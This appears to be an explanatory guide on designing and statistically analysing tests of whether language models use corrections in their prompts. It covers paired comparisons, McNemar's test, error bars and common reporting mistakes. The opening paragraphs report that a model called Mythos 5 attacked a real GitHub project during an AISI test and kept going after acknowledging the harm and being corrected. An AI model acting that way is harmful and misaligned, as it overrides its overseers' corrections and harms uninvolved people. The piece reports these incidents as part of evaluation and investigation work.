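Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement covers the three incidents described here and a fourth from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not yet examined the fourth incident in the same depth. METR will have access to other transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript so other researchers can check its interpretation.

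The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and stopped all related tests. AISI had switched off the safety filters, which are on for ordinary users, to measure the model's abilities.

In a news report, Kumari writes that AISI and Anthropic published their findings on 23 October. She writes that AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 in replays that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm, but continued anyway. Anthropic's replays from one point in the record led to the attack in 83% of cases for Mythos 5 and 0–13% for three other models.

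The model acknowledged an explicit correction and then disregarded it, which is more direct evidence of failing to use information than its response to certificate details. This is also hard to reconcile with the PyPI record, where one plain statement stopped the original action every time. The two tests used different records and different messages, one about a person and the other about a computer. Inserting the same sentence into both records, immediately before the action, would show whether the results differ because of the wording or because of what the model had already done.

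## Designing the test and reporting the result

Anthropic's investigators had to work backwards from records of past runs. A tester who starts from scratch can choose the conditions in advance, so each comparison changes only one thing. The price-list test needs a few additions to do this.

### Before the first run

The tester first writes down the claim, naming the model, the task, the presentations and the expected direction of the difference. Here, the claim is that the model computes order totals less accurately when the correction is at the top of the prompt than when it is just before the question. A claim about corrections in general would require testing many corrections on different subjects, because 200 orders with the same price list test only one correction.

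The tester next writes the correction and the result that should change if the model applies it. For an order of ten units, the total should be 140 instead of 120. The tester should record both figures for every order, because a wrong answer of 120 suggests that the model used the old price, while 130 suggests some other mistake. Recording both also identifies orders that have the same total at either price because they are small enough for the minimum charge to apply. The tester can leave these orders out of every condition or accept a withheld rate above zero.

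The tester then builds the conditions in the table, where each prompt has two places for an added sentence. The filler could be "The office has opened at 9 each morning since March", and a prompt that needs two fillers could also include a similar sentence about parking.

| Condition | Listed price | Top of the prompt | Just before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 12 | Empty | Empty |
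| Matched filler | 12 | Filler | Filler |
| Correction at the top | 12 | Correction | Filler |
| Correction before the question | 12 | Filler | Correction |
| Clean | 14 | Filler | Filler |

The last four prompts are almost equally long, so a difference between any two of them is not due to length. A sixth condition can detect a model that accepts every message in its prompt. For example, the list could give the right price of 14 while an added sentence says a customer has asked for a price of 11.

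A missing condition can hide large effects. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied models that pick a software tool for a request or decline if no tool fits. Developers often restrict such a model's output to a fixed list of answers, which also makes it stop after one line. To separate these two changes, Lee added a condition in which the model could write anything but had to stop after the first line. In Korean, stopping early lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 20.0 points on requests it should decline, and the restriction raised it by 19.5. Without the added condition, the test would have shown only the net change of −0.5 points.

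Lee's software also runs only if the prompts in all three conditions are identical. Prompts in a presentation test must differ, but software can check that they differ only in the two places where sentences are added.

Independent readers then check that the presentations convey the same information. The tester gives each reader one version without explaining the purpose, and asks for the current price, the total of a sample order and any reason to doubt the price. If readers of one version report more doubts, the tester should revise the prompts, for example by dating the list. Wang and colleagues used two language models to check their contradictory passages. The models flagged possible faults in 266 items, and a human reviewer removed 64 of those. Two annotators then independently reviewed each of 150 sampled items, and both approved 149.

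The recitation check should go in separate copies of the prompts so that it does not affect the totals. Each placement needs its own check.

Wang and colleagues used a separate task of this sort to ask models whether a true passage about the wrong year, place or person applied to the question. The models correctly answered that it did not in 62.4% of cases. On those questions, they still chose the passage's wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given no other passage.

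Before running the test, the tester also writes down the main comparison, the number of orders, the rules for scoring and exclusions, and the smallest difference that would matter. Lee registered two predictions about Korean before collecting data, and reported that both had failed. The tester should run the conditions in mixed order, using the same model version and settings. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that evaluations often treat models as deterministic, although random sampling, hardware and the test environment make their outputs vary.

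### Analysing the two placements as pairs

The model received the same 200 orders with the correction in each placement, so each order gives a pair of results.

| | Right with correction before the question | Wrong with correction before the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with correction at the top | 104 | 6 | 110 |
| Wrong with correction at the top | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

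Moving the correction next to the question fixed 66 orders and broke 6, for a net gain of 60, or 30 points. The six broken orders may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Running one placement twice would show how many results change by chance.

The *standard error* measures how much the 30-point difference would typically vary between samples of orders. To calculate it, give each order a score d of +1 if only the later placement was right, −1 if only the earlier one was, and 0 if the results agreed. The average score is (66 − 6)/200 = 0.30. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from such differences:

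SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

Here dᵢ is the score of order i, d̄ is the average score and n is the number of orders. The squared scores add up to 72, so the sum in the formula is 72 − 200 × 0.30² = 54, and

SE = √[54 / (200 × 199)] = 0.037

or about 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 3.7, which is about 23 to 37 points.

If the tester had used different orders for each placement, the same success rates would give a standard error of 4.3 points. Pairing reduces the error because an order that is hard in one placement tends to be hard in the other. Readers cannot work out the paired standard error from the success rates alone. If moving the correction had fixed 60 orders and broken none, the rates would still be 55% and 85%, but the standard error would be 3.2 points. With 90 fixed and 30 broken, it would be 5.1 points.

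McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If placement made no difference, an order whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the 72 changed orders would split roughly 36 to 36. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual statistic, where b and c are the numbers that changed in each direction:

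χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|66 − 6| − 1)² / 72 = 48.3

A value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, uses an exact version that treats each changed result as a coin toss. For the price list, the exact version gives a *p-value* of less than one in a trillion, which is the probability of getting a split at least this uneven by chance.

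A tiny p-value does not mean a large effect. McNemar's test ignores orders that have the same result in both placements. With 2,000 orders and the same 72 changes, the p-value would be the same, but the use contrast would be only 3 points.

The paired scores also help the tester plan the next test. Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, at the 5% level, is

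n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

where Var(d) is the variance of the paired scores. If the placements again give different results on 36% of orders, 200 orders are enough to detect a difference of about 12 points. Detecting 5 points would take about 1,100.

### Statistical traps

Suppose the tester had only 20 different orders and ran each ten times in both placements. That also gives 200 pairs, but Miller points out that a standard error computed across all the runs is wrong because they are not independent. Runs of the same order tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten runs of an order always agreed, the test would have only 20 independent results. The standard error would be about √10 times as large, close to 12 points, and the interval would run from about 7 to 53. The simplest fix is to average the runs of each order and apply the formula to the 20 averages.

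Results for questions that share a passage, or for orders that share a correction, are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled when Miller took the shared passages into account. *evalci* (2026) describes a model-comparison software library that handles this by resampling whole groups of related results rather than single answers.

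Asking each question more than once reduces noise in the measured success rate. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the success rate by a third, and asking it four times halves it. Repeated runs can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test.

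**Floors and ceilings.** The usual standard error of a success rate p over n trials is √[p(1 − p)/n]. If a model gets none of 20 orders right, this formula gives zero, as if the tester knew the true rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses simulated tests to show that intervals based on the normal distribution are usually too narrow when there are few questions. Even with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

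For single success rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 0 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. The choice of method matters much less with 200 orders and rates far from 0% and 100%. For the price-list difference, a Bayesian calculation gives an interval of 22 to 37 percentage points, starting from the assumption that all divisions of the orders among the four cells are equally likely.

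A better interval doesn't help if both placements reach 100%, as they did for Ni's correct notes with explanations. A trial with separate orders can help the tester find a suitable difficulty.

**Comparing significance instead of effects.** Finding that the correction helps significantly in one placement but not in another doesn't show that placement matters, because the difference between the two effects may not be significant. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern give an example in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). One effect is 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and the other is 10 with a standard error of 10, which is not. The difference is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

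The mistake can also occur with results far from the 5% threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would call no evidence and strong evidence. If they come from two identical experiments, the estimates differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of their difference. A tester comparing placements should therefore test the use contrast directly.

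**Choosing the wording after seeing the results.** Suppose a tester tries ten wordings of the correction, each on 50 different orders, and the true success rate is 70% for all ten. By chance alone, the best wording will score about 80% on average and the worst about 60%. Reporting only these two would suggest a use contrast of about 20 points where none exists. In a supplement to the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, Greenland, Senn and others warn that selecting analyses by their p-values can produce small p-values even if the tested hypothesis is correct. Gelman, in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes*, writes that when data are noisy and effects are small, selecting significant results leads to overestimates of the effects, often with the wrong sign.

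The remedy is to choose the wording on one set of orders and measure its effect on another. The tester should also correct for the number of comparisons made, including those left out of the report. The five conditions in the table allow ten pairwise comparisons. Holm's method, one of two that *evalci* offers, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Wang and colleagues instead named two main comparisons, used stricter 97.5% intervals for them, and called the other results descriptive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) develops a method for comparing several models that can also be used for tests with more than two presentations. It can account for both shared questions and groups of related questions.

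Dropping items after the model has answered can distort the result. Suppose that with the correction at the top, the model responds to 40 of the 200 orders by asking which price applies. If the tester discards these as unusable, the success rate rises from 55% to 69% (110 of 160) and the use contrast falls from 30 points to 16, even though the model has computed no more totals correctly. In Lee's study, when no tool fitted the request, restricting the output corrected 698 wrong responses. Of these, 545 had originally contained no readable answer, so excluding unreadable answers would have hidden most of the improvement.

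An exclusion is safe if its reason existed before the model answered and the tester applies it to every condition. Leaving out orders below the minimum charge is therefore safe, but leaving out orders on which the model failed the recitation check may not be, because placement could also affect recitation. Wang and colleagues selected questions based on the model's answers in other conditions. This kept the questions the same for both orderings of the passages, but the results apply only to questions the model could already answer. They kept abstentions in the denominator.

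A non-significant difference does not show that two conditions are equal. Suppose placing the correction before or after the price list makes a difference of 2 points, with a standard error of 3.7. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to 9 points, so it includes zero but also a 9-point difference, or 18 of 200 orders. To claim that the placements are practically equal, the tester must set in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval is within that margin. This interval fits within a margin of 10 points but not one of 5.

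### A study with an unresolved confound

Mao's *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) has several of these problems. Three small open models repeatedly called a tool that occasionally failed. As failures became rarer, Mao measured how many words the models used to explain a failure and how confident they said they were, from 0 to 100. Mao also varied when the models had to explain a failure and whether the software reported it to them or left them to notice it.

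Mao says that the main results combine both levels of visibility, and calls this "an unresolved confound, not a settled null result". That is a fair description of the combined results. Both levels occurred equally often at each failure rate, so combining them could not by itself create a trend across rates, but it could hide a trend that exists at only one level.

A later analysis in the same paper separates the two levels for the condition in which models had to explain every failure immediately. Telling the models about the failure lowered their stated confidence by 26.55 points. Mao notes that this drop is about as large as the whole rise in average confidence as failures became rarer.

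Mao then tested whether visibility also changed the shape of the confidence curve. A first test with 120 failures was inconclusive, so Mao added 90 more and obtained a p-value of 0.584. Mao concludes that visibility shifts the curve's "level, not its shape", but doesn't state how small a difference would count as equal. The estimated difference in curvature was 0.59 with a standard error of 1.07, so its 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 2.7. The overall curvature, estimated for both levels together, was −3.89, so the data are still consistent with a difference about two thirds that size. The overall curvature was not significant either, so the study had not established that the shape was curved.

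An effect on explanation length also lost significance in the larger sample. Telling the models about a failure shortened explanations by 5.15 words in the first 120 cases (p = 0.0095) and by 3.71 words in all 210 (p = 0.109). Mao reports the change and withdraws the earlier claim. The two estimates are close, though, and the loss of significance does not show that the effect is zero.

The analysis also treats the 210 failures as separate observations, although they come from only three models. When told about a failure, Llama gave a confidence of zero in all 35 cases, so most of those cases added little new information. Average confidence fell by 33.1 points for Llama, 12.1 for Mistral and 22.3 for Qwen. Counting each model as one observation gives an average drop of 22.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 49. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about these three models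 than about language models in general.

Mao reports 18 significance tests without correcting for their number, and warns readers to treat them as exploratory. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level about 60% of the time. The p-value for the confidence gap, 0.0060, is above the strictest common threshold for 18 tests, which is 0.05/18, or 0.0028.

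The study also shows how too few trials can make a behaviour look absent. None of the 90 original runs at the three lowest failure rates contained a tool failure, so an early analysis appeared to show the collapse in explanations that Mao had predicted. Mao gives the probability of seeing no failures as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials. At a rate of 0.001, a run of 50 trials has no failures 95% of the time. By the same formula, a model that ignores a correction in 1% of orders would make no such error in a test of 50 orders about 61% of the time.

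### Wording the result

A report should state the comparison behind each result. For each pattern of results, the table gives the strongest claim it supports and a common overstatement of that claim. The supported claims use the price-list figures where they exist.

| Result | Strongest permitted sentence | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% right with the correction withheld, no other condition tested | "The model got few totals right without the current price." | "The model cannot apply a price change." |
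| 5% right without the correction, 55% with it at the top | "Adding this sentence at the top raised accuracy by 50 points." | "The model uses corrections." |
| 55% right with the correction at the top, 85% with it before the question | "Moving the sentence raised accuracy by 30 points (95% interval 23 to 37) on orders of this kind." | "The model ignores corrections at the top of a prompt." |
| 98% right when asked the price, 55% right on totals | "The model could nearly always state the price on request, but often gave a wrong total." | "The model knew the price and chose to ignore it." |
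| Low success in every placement, high success in the clean condition | "None of the placements tried was enough for reliable totals." | "The model cannot use this information." |
| Interval for the use contrast includes zero and extends beyond the margin | "The test found no clear difference, but does not rule out one of up to 9 points." | "Placement makes no difference." |
| Whole interval within a margin of 10 points set in advance | "Any difference between these placements is probably smaller than 10 points." | "The model is insensitive to placement." |
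| An edit to a recorded session makes an action less frequent | "This edit reduced the action when the model continued from this point." | "The model acted because it held a false belief." |

Readers can check such sentences only if the report contains enough detail. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test, and that error bars on published results often lack a clear label. The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to say what variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. A report on a test of corrections should contain:

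- the claim and main comparison as written before the test, and any later changes
- the model version, settings and dates of the runs
- the full prompt for every condition, including the filler
- the number of different corrections, questions and runs per question
- the success rate in every condition, including withheld and clean, with a labelled confidence interval
- the paired table for the main comparison
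- the recitation results for each presentation
- refusals, unreadable answers and exclusions in each condition
- the scoring rules and, if a model did the grading, how often people agreed with it
- every wording and comparison tried, including those that showed no effect
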